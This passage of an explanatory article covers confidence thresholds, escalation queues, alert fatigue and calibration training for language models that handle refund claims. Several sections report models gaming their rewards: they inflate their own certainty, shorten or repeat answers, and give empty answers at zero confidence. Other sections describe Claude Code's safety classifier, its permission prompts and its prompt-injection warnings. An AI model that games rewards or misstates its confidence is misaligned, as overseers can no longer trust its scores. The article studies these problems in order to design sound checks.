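where the outcome is, for example, to answer, abstain or escalate. If 70 of 1,000 old claims that used to go to an employee now go out automatically, or the reverse, D is 7%. The number doesn't show whether the new outcomes are better, but it identifies the 70 claims to inspect. It also misses any claim that the program still handles automatically but now decides differently, so the retailer should compare the decisions as well.

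Checking only the claims the new model is unsure about would be a poor way to find what an update broke. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested several signals, including the new model's confidence, and found none that reliably predicted across tasks and models which cases an update would break. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where the vendor allows it, rerunning the test set whenever any setting changes, and going back to the old version if reliability falls. A vendor-hosted model is worth checking on a schedule even if nobody has announced an update.

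### Training a model to pass the gate

The most direct way to make a score unreliable is to reward the model for high scores. Suppose the retailer pays a contractor to increase coverage, and the contractor trains the model on unlabeled claims, rewarding it whenever its confidence exceeds 0.9. The model could earn this reward by becoming more accurate or just by becoming more confident, because the reward doesn't depend on whether its answers are correct.

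Researchers have run similar experiments for a different purpose. Labelled problems are expensive, so several teams tried rewarding models for their own certainty instead of for right answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reported better results on five sets of maths and science questions, while warning that an overconfident model could make the method fail catastrophically. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) found that a model learned to exploit a fixed confidence scorer, but found no exploitation when the scorer was updated along with the model. With the updated scorer, the confidence scores also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

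He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, rewarded a small Qwen model for giving the answer that most of its own attempts agreed on. At first it improved about as fast as a model rewarded for right answers, but as training continued, its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. All five kinds of certainty reward they compared led to the same rise and fall, at different speeds. Even with the most stable settings they could find, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

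Their mathematics shows why. Let p be the share of attempts that give the majority answer. If training ran to completion on one round of rewards, the new share would be

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β controls how far training may move the model from its starting point. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, then 92%, then 97% in three rounds. Real training moves more gradually, but in the same direction. The formula contains nothing about whether the answer is right. If the majority misread the receipt, three rounds would turn a claim that a gate at 0.9 would have escalated into one that it pays or rejects automatically.

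When He and colleagues trained the model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, it became more certain of the answer it already preferred. This helps if the model is usually right when it is confident, which may explain the early gains. Training on 128 problems or fewer didn't cause a collapse.

Some models raised their confidence scores in ways that had little to do with the question. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers shorter, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding certainty averaged over tokens encouraged repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

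Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems, rewarding it for its own certainty. Its typical response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or fewer. With one of these certainty rewards, accuracy fell to 9.3% after 200 steps, while a model rewarded for passing real tests reached 15.4% after 100. Confidence rose for both right and wrong programs, and the gap between their scores narrowed. A system that accepts programs above a fixed confidence threshold therefore accepts more wrong ones, and a new threshold separates right from wrong less well.

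Other papers report similar results. In *Less Data Approximates More* (2026), the model trained on certainty alone ended with the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy of the models compared. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) constructs a simple case in which accuracy provably rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 as training on certainty continues, so a team that measured accuracy only halfway through would see the improvement and miss the collapse.

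Most of these experiments used certainty calculated from token probabilities or agreement, not confidence stated by the model. A stated number may be even easier to inflate, because the model can simply write "0.95" without changing its answer. A developer can also create this pressure without training the model. Trying 20 prompts and keeping the one that escalates the fewest claims selects for high scores, and the developer may end up with the most overconfident prompt. People who supply the input can also manipulate stated confidence, for instance when a customer includes text in a claim to influence it.

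He and colleagues see more promise in rewards from outside the model, such as whether a program runs or a proof passes a checker, because these don't become easier to satisfy as the model grows more certain. The retailer can likewise reward correct decisions on claims that employees have checked, and judge any increase in coverage by the error rate in fresh random audits. Rewarding the confidence number as well needs care. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and Motani, 2026) shows that a badly designed reward can favor wrong answers that make the model's low confidence look accurate.

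## What does research on ignored alarms say about escalation?

The retailer's gate escalates 200 claims a day, and the calculations so far assume that employees give each one the same attention. Hospitals and computer-security teams have long used similar systems, in which software flags possibly dangerous cases and people decide what to do. People in both fields dismiss most of the flags. This is often called alert fatigue, though much of it may be a sensible response to flags that are usually wrong.

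### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 1% are harmful. A detector flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. That makes 90 true flags and 495 false ones, so only 15% of the flags are real. In general,

share of flags that are real = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of actions that are harmful (the base rate), s is the share of harmful actions that the detector flags, and f is the share of harmless actions that it flags. The same detector gives very different results at different base rates.

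| Share of actions that are harmful | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% |

Catching more harmful actions barely raises the share of flags that are real. If 1% of actions are harmful, catching all of them would raise that share from 15% to 17%. Cutting false flags from 5% of harmless actions to 1% would instead raise it to 48%. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, credits Axelsson with formalising this base-rate problem for security alerts and describes it as a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later.

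A well-set gate also produces mostly false alarms. Given the retailer's costs, the program should escalate any claim with more than a 5% chance of error, so the model will be right on nearly 19 in 20 of the claims that barely fail the gate. In the earlier audit example, the model was wrong on 50 of the 200 escalated claims, so employees would agree with it three times out of four.

### How people respond to alarms

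Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact or when a patient has a recorded allergy. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts (*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, 2006). Two more recent papers put the average override rate for interaction alerts at 90% (*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems*, 2024) and 80% (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, 2025).

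A high override rate doesn't show that doctors are careless. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 68% of 496 overrides appropriate, even though they came from the 62 clinicians who overrode drug interaction alerts most often. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Estimates of the inappropriate share ranged from 3% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, and only five of their 44 studies looked at clinical outcomes.

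Sepsis alerts show how a poor score adds to the problem. Epic, a medical-records company, supplies hospitals with a model that, every 15 minutes, scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it against 38,455 stays at a Michigan hospital system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

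Epic has since released a much better model, but most of its alerts are still false. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The system with the best AUROC, 0.92, had four false flags for every correct one, because only 1.8% of its visits involved sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a threshold copied from one hospital could work badly at another.

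Attacks on computer networks are rarer still. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million alerts from one security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's network. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% were linked to successful attacks, or about five on a day with 50,000 alerts.

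Not all the remaining alerts were errors. About 27% of the alerts came from attacks that failed, and 49% from activity that matched a rule but had a legitimate business reason. Researchers disagree about whether to call the second kind false alarms. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) cites a 2019 study which concluded that false positives had no significant impact on security operations centres.

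Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 analysts at a European centre six cases drawn from the centre's own alarms. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was real in 83% of their answers, but gave the right reason in only 39%. The sample is small, but the result suggests that analysts can judge alarms fairly well when they have only a few to look at. Wrong reasons could still mislead a company that uses its reviewers' explanations to improve a gate, since an employee may be right to overrule the model on a refund but wrong about why the model failed.

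### Habituation or good judgement?

People may ignore an alarm through habituation, responding less because they have seen it too often, even though it is as reliable as ever. They may also reasonably discount an alarm that they have learned is usually wrong. At the retailer's costs, a flag is worth checking only if it is real more than 5% of the time, so it would be sensible to ignore flags that were real 1.8% of the time.

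Clinicians seem to reason in much the same way. One clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* could not recall ever catching a new case of sepsis because of the sepsis flag. Another considered false positives tolerable for more serious problems, where the larger potential loss justifies checking less reliable flags.

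Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the possible reasons clinicians ignore alerts. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, covering about 1.3 million reminders (to give a vaccine, for example) and 326,000 drug alerts.

- **Number of reminders.** Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder that a clinician received per visit.
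- **Repeats.** Acceptance was 10% lower for each five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.
- **Workload.** The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference.
- **Time since launch.** Of six new reminders, only one had an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. It was a flu-vaccine reminder, and the fall probably reflected patients who had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

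The results for repeats fit discounting at least as well as habituation. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeat reminders for the same patient if they had overridden the first one, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. A clinician with a good reason to ignore a reminder in March will often still have that reason in June. But Ancker and colleagues didn't check which overrides were appropriate, and they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts.

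Six reminders are also too few to rule out habituation. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites another, in which overrides of drug-allergy alerts rose over time. Neither result proves habituation, because doctors may instead have learned that the alerts were rarely useful.

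A third possibility is probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it is real. A person who did this would check about 90 of the 585 flags in the example. If they couldn't tell which flags were real, they would find only about 14 of the 90 harmful actions. Checking every flag would be better if missed actions do serious harm, and checking none would be better if they do little.

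Studies rarely measure fatigue in a way that could separate these causes. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, which was based on the number of alerts. They recommend looking for a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline. They also suggest comparing kinds of alert, since someone who overrides every kind at the same rate is more likely to be fatigued than someone who overrides mainly the useless ones.

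The retailer could do the same by adding a few claims with known errors to the employees' queue. If employees catch fewer of these errors late in the day than early, and the rest of the queue hasn't changed, habituation is a likely cause and shorter shifts may help. If they miss errors mainly in a category where the model is nearly always right, they are probably discounting, and the gate needs a better score for that category.

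### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked its users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described how users stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier examines each tool call and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous, without asking the user.

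Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most commands are probably safe. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

The trial gives better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. The classifier then judged the same commands. This table is derived from the published figures.

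| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%, because the testers rejected just 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed.

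Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like habituation, because the planted command was just as dangerous later. But a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Testers who click through quickly may also see more prompts, which would put more careless people in the late group.

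Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells Claude Code, and agents that run without interruption get more work done. The company reports that business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't harm their own projects, and developers might be more careful with their own code. The announcement gives no rate of false blocks for the trial, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would also catch every dangerous one.

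Other evidence is mixed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test on deliberately ambiguous cases in which the classifier in an earlier version of auto mode missed most of the risky actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

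The trial suggests that for clearly dangerous commands, an automated check can be far better than a person who has to approve every step. It doesn't show that people are bad at reviewing a short list of doubtful cases, which is what a good gate would send them.

### Can a program have alert fatigue?

An ordinary program applies the same rule to its thousandth warning as to its first. Each false alarm still costs money by triggering a retry, a search or a call to a stronger model, but it doesn't make the program less likely to act on the next alarm. The classifier's steady results over long sessions suggest that a model-based check can be equally consistent.

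It's less clear what happens when a language model reads the warnings itself. When Claude Code's screening flags a web page as possibly containing instructions meant to hijack Claude, it adds a warning to the text that Claude reads. After 20 warnings about harmless pages, Claude might take the next one less seriously. This is plausible because models pick up patterns from their prompts, and judge models react to how doubt is worded. But none of the studies described here tested it. The classifier's results don't answer the question either, because the classifier was judging commands, not reading a series of false warnings.

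A developer could test whether false warnings lead a model to ignore true ones by giving it the same true warning after 0, 10 and 50 false ones and measuring how often it acts on the true one. The developer should also vary how reliable the earlier warnings were. A model that ignores a source after 50 false warnings may be sensibly discounting that source, but if it also ignores a source whose warnings were usually right, the problem is closer to habituation. Making a separate call for each check would prevent both, since the model wouldn't see the earlier warnings, but the model then couldn't learn which sources are unreliable.

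Even a consistent program often depends on people in the end. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, so the prompts go to the users whose sessions produced the most alarms.

### Escalation queues have a fixed capacity

Suppose the retailer's employees can review 240 claims in an eight-hour day. If claims arrive at random and the team works like a single server, a standard queueing formula gives the average time until a claim is finished:

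average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 200 escalated claims a day, this is 1/40 of a working day, or 12 minutes. It rises to 48 minutes with 230 claims and a full working day with 239. Above 240, the queue keeps growing. A model update that lowered confidence slightly and raised escalations from 200 to 300 a day would add 60 claims to the backlog every day. After ten days, the backlog would be two and a half days' work.

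The survey on security alerts defines an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts that nobody decides on, and treats a high rate as a sign of alert fatigue. At 300 escalations a day, the retailer's rate would be 20%. What happens to the unreviewed claims depends on the program's default. If it pays any claim that has waited two days, a full queue means that some escalated claims are approved without review, even though nobody has changed the threshold. If it holds them, customers wait. It may be better to review the claims with the highest expected loss first, so that those left unreviewed have the lowest.

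A stricter gate also sends the queue more claims that the model got right. This table uses the 2,000 old claims from the risk–coverage example, 240 of which the model got wrong.

| Claims escalated | Wrong decisions among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 160 | 40% |
| 800 | 212 | 27% |
| 1,200 | 228 | 19% |
| 1,600 | 236 | 15% |

Doubling the queue from 800 to 1,600 adds only 24 wrong decisions to it. If employees catch 90% of the errors in the shorter queue, they correct 191. If the longer queue lowers their catch rate to 80%, they correct 189. The retailer would pay for 800 more reviews and fix two fewer mistakes. The size of the drop is invented, but Ancker and colleagues' results suggest that the catch rate may well depend on what the gate sends them.

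The catch rate also determines whether the queue is worth having at all. If a share p of the escalated decisions are wrong and employees catch a share r of those, a $5 review pays for itself only when

p × r × $100 > $5

With 25% of escalated decisions wrong, employees need to catch at least 20% of the errors for the reviews to cover their cost. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, they would correct about 7 of the 50 errors in a day's queue, preventing about $680 in losses with reviews that cost $1,000. A quick glance costs less than $5, so the real loss might be smaller, but the retailer would still be paying for reviews that missed most errors.

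### Muting an alarm or delaying it

People who can't keep up with alarms often change the system that produces them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitoring, describes hospitals that disabled alarms because earlier experience with them had exhausted the nurses. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Anthropic now disables the broadest ones in auto mode.

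Each exception to an alarm rule may be reasonable, but people rarely go back to remove one. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. When a rule raises too many false alarms, maintainers can add an exclusion so that the rule ignores, for example, a backup program that behaves like an intruder. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added.

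Maintainers withdrew exclusions no faster when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a kind of attack. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that while someone has to add an exclusion to stop the noise, no one is responsible for removing it later. Removal also takes more knowledge, because someone has to find out why the exclusion exists and whether the reason still applies. Many of the old exclusions may still be justified, and companies that use the rules may manage their own copies differently.

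The retailer could easily make the same mistake. Employees might notice that they always approve the model's decisions on one supplier's receipts, and an engineer might then exempt that supplier from the gate. If the supplier starts printing the day before the month a year later, the program could reject valid claims without escalating them. An expiry date on each exemption would force someone to reconsider it, and random audits of exempt claims could reveal the problem sooner.

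Software can also reduce false alarms by waiting to see whether a problem goes away. Hospitals do this when they silence further sepsis alerts for a patient after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts but wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

Waiting is more dangerous when there is little time to act. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, when the software detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber called this delay action suppression and had added it because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason.

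The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the delay took up one of those seconds. The software then sounded an alert and began to slow the car, which hit her at 39 miles per hour. The operator had been looking at a phone for much of the trip. The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and linked it to the complacency that develops when people supervise automation that usually works.

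By the time the software detected the emergency, the braking it was allowed to use could no longer have prevented the collision, but braking at once would have reduced the speed of impact. Uber's design relied on the operator to respond during a one-second delay, but the software gave no warning until the delay was over. Uber removed the delay after the crash.

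## How can a model be trained to state calibrated confidence?

Language models first learn to predict text, and later training rewards them for good answers. The usual rewards don't encourage a model to state its confidence honestly, and some encourage it to sound sure.

### Why ordinary training favours overconfidence

Many chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model, called a reward model, scores each answer by how much people would probably like it, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score well. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared the scores reward models gave the same answer when it was stated with high confidence and with low confidence. All the reward models tested tended to score the high-confidence version higher, some much more strongly than others. Chatbots trained this way were overconfident on all five datasets examined.

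For maths and other tasks with checkable answers, developers usually replace the reward model with a program that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model is reading a blurred purchase date, and its best guess has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing scores 0.3 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so the reward favours guessing. The guess also gets the same reward whether the model states its confidence as 0.99 or 0.3, so training on this reward doesn't correct the stated confidence.

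In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but the model then gave almost all its answers a confidence between 0.9 and 1. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Calibration error still fell, from 0.53 to 0.37, because more of the confident answers were now right. On six unfamiliar question sets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

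### Confidence targets

Tests of finished models reward guessing too. Of the ten popular tests listed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini avoids many errors by abstaining (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*).

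Their remedy is the confidence target t described earlier, which penalizes a wrong answer by t/(1 − t). This is equivalent to giving partial credit for abstaining. At a target of 0.75, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3. Adding 3 to each score and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0, which rewards the same choices and may be easier to understand.

Kalai and colleagues want the scoring rule stated in the prompt because a hidden penalty favours whichever model happens to be about as cautious as the penalty requires. They tried to reduce errors in four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, by having each model answer a question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This cut errors but also lowered accuracy for all four. A developer judged on accuracy would therefore have a reason not to adopt the method, but giving credit for abstaining changes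 that incentive.

A single target teaches a model to judge only whether its chance of being right is above or below that target. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, little better than the 0.37 from ordinary training. A retailer whose threshold depends on the size of the refund needs a more precise estimate of the model's chance of being right.

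### Rewarding an honest number

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), rewards the answer and the stated probability together.

1. The model reasons about the question, answers it, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong, and states a probability q that the answer is right.
2. A program checks the answer and sets Y to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
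3. The response earns

   reward = Y − (q − Y)²

4. Training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. The researchers compared 32 responses to each question.

A right answer at 0.9 earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one at 0.9 earns −0.81. Suppose the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. These are its average rewards for different stated probabilities:

| Stated probability | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
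|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The honest report earns the most. In general, if the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q = p, so honesty always maximizes the average reward for a given answer. The average reward is then p², so finding a better answer also raises it. Replacing an answer that has a 40% chance of being correct with one that has a 70% chance raises the average reward from 0.16 to 0.49.

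RLCR is also equivalent to testing a model on every confidence target at once. Tan and colleagues show that a weighted average of confidence-target scores produces a reward of this kind. Suppose a model states 0.8, and we treat it as answering under every target below 0.8 and abstaining under every target above it. If each target t has a weight of 2(1 − t), a right answer earns

∫ (from t = 0 to 0.8) 2(1 − t) dt = 0.96

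and a wrong one earns −0.64. These are exactly the RLCR rewards for a stated probability of 0.8.

### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the training set would include questions the model couldn't answer from the text. They also tried training a separate classifier of the same size to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, which takes more compute.

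| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six unfamiliar sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with separate classifier | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and reduced accuracy by only about one point. The model also used the whole range of confidence, so a gate can be set at more thresholds. On unfamiliar questions, the calibration error was 0.21, which is still large. When the model gave several conflicting answers to one of these questions, its probabilities for them often added up to more than 1.

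Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped its analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but it used 113 tokens per question instead of 249. A retailer that handles 1,000 claims a day might accept the larger error to save tokens, since nobody reads the analysis.

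Before RLCR training, the researchers also tried teaching a model to write better analyses, using 500 examples written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. This raised AUROC on maths from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions was 44%, compared with 51% for plain RLCR. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. A gate would have received a well-formed answer with a reasonable confidence score. Adding a prompt line that warned against this mistake brought accuracy back to about 50%.

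### Fine-tuning the confidence alone

RLCR changes how a model answers as well as how it rates its answers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train only the rating. The model answers a question and reaches the point where it would write its confidence. The method reads the probability it gives to each number from 0 to 100 and calculates a loss, which training then reduces:

loss = Σ (from i = 0 to 100) P(model writes i) × (Y − i/100)²

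Suppose the model has an 80% chance of writing "90" and a 20% chance of writing "50". The loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.70 if its answer is wrong and 0.06 if it's right. The paper proves that the average loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right. The method needs only one response per question and a record of whether the answer was right.

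Calibration error fell for all three models after they were trained on HotpotQA, but by very different amounts. The last two columns show averages of the published results for four datasets not used in that training.

| | HotpotQA: before | After | Unfamiliar sets: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

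AUROC improved too, so the method did more than lower every rating. Although the models had trained only on numbers, they also ranked their answers better than the untrained models when asked for "high", "medium" or "low". This is encouraging because Ghosh and colleagues found little agreement between confidence stated in numbers and in words in untrained models.

### Adjusting the probability of the decision

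A gate can also use the probability that the model gives to the decision itself, such as the token "pay". In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) explain why right-or-wrong rewards can't calibrate this probability in a model that reasons before deciding. They sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models. For every model and task, at least 94% of the responses gave the final decision a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning makes some of a model's existing responses more likely, and these models produced almost no responses with moderate confidence to reinforce.

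The researchers then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model switched its decision in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision again had a probability close to 1. The probability of the final token therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option, and it can be high even when the reasoning is faulty.

The method trains the reasoning with the usual reward but treats the decision token separately. If the decision was right, training pushes its probability towards 1. If it was wrong, training pushes all the options towards equal probability, or 0.5 each for "pay" and "reject". Pushing the chosen option's probability any lower could make the model write a decision that contradicts its own reasoning.

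These targets leave some overconfidence in the score. If similar decisions between two options are right 70% of the time, training aims for a probability of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A retailer that wants its software to act only on decisions with at least a 95% chance of being right would have to raise its threshold from 0.95 to 0.975.

In practice, the method still lowered calibration error by 3 to 8 percentage points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, and it changed accuracy by less than 3 points. These results held in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, half of which used unfamiliar datasets. Training the models to give a decision without reasoning produced better calibration on the familiar datasets, but somewhat lower accuracy. Yaldiz and colleagues' main results cover only accuracy and calibration error, so they don't show whether the method also ranks decisions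 better.

### When a wrong answer earns more

A model rewarded only for calibration can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating a probability of 0. Damani and colleagues took a model that got 63% of HotpotQA questions right and continued training it only to reduce the squared error of its stated confidence. It learned to give empty or trivial answers at zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to about 0%.

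Adding a reward for correctness closes the loophole only if that reward is large enough. Tan and colleagues call the problem confidence reward hacking. One of the schemes they tested is RLCR with double the weight on squared error:

reward = Y − 2(q − Y)²

Honesty is still the best policy for any given answer, but an honest model now earns 2p² − p on average instead of p².

| Chance that the best answer is right | RLCR, honest report | Double weight, honest report | Deliberately wrong answer at 0 |
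|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |

The model has a 30% chance of getting the blurred date right, and an honest attempt loses 0.12 on average. Writing "unknown" with a confidence of 0 loses nothing, so training would teach the model to stop trying whenever its chance of being right is below 50%.

To state the condition that rules this out, let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that a scheme with smooth rewards is safe if and only if it meets two requirements:

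- Honest reports earn the most. This requires f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c at every confidence, with neither side ever positive.
- As confidence approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one, so f(0) ≥ g(0).

The second requirement works because an honest model's average reward changes with its chance of being right at a rate of f(p) − g(p), the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one. This gap is smallest at zero confidence, so if it isn't negative there, a better chance of being right never lowers the average reward. RLCR barely meets the requirement because both rewards are 0 at zero confidence. If the weight on the calibration term is doubled, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Any weight above 1 fails, so a developer who increases it to improve calibration also creates an incentive to answer wrongly.

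The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, fails at any weight because its penalty for a right answer at zero confidence is infinite. Damani and colleagues demonstrated this on a small prediction task. With the logarithmic score, the model gave an invalid answer at zero confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its calibration error was 0.00. With squared error, its accuracy was 34%.

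Tan and colleagues looked for the same behaviour on ordinary datasets. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training with different rewards on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, and on the easiest group of questions in DeepMath, a set of maths problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 63% | 43% | 21% | 53% |
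| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% | 51% |
| Double weight | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

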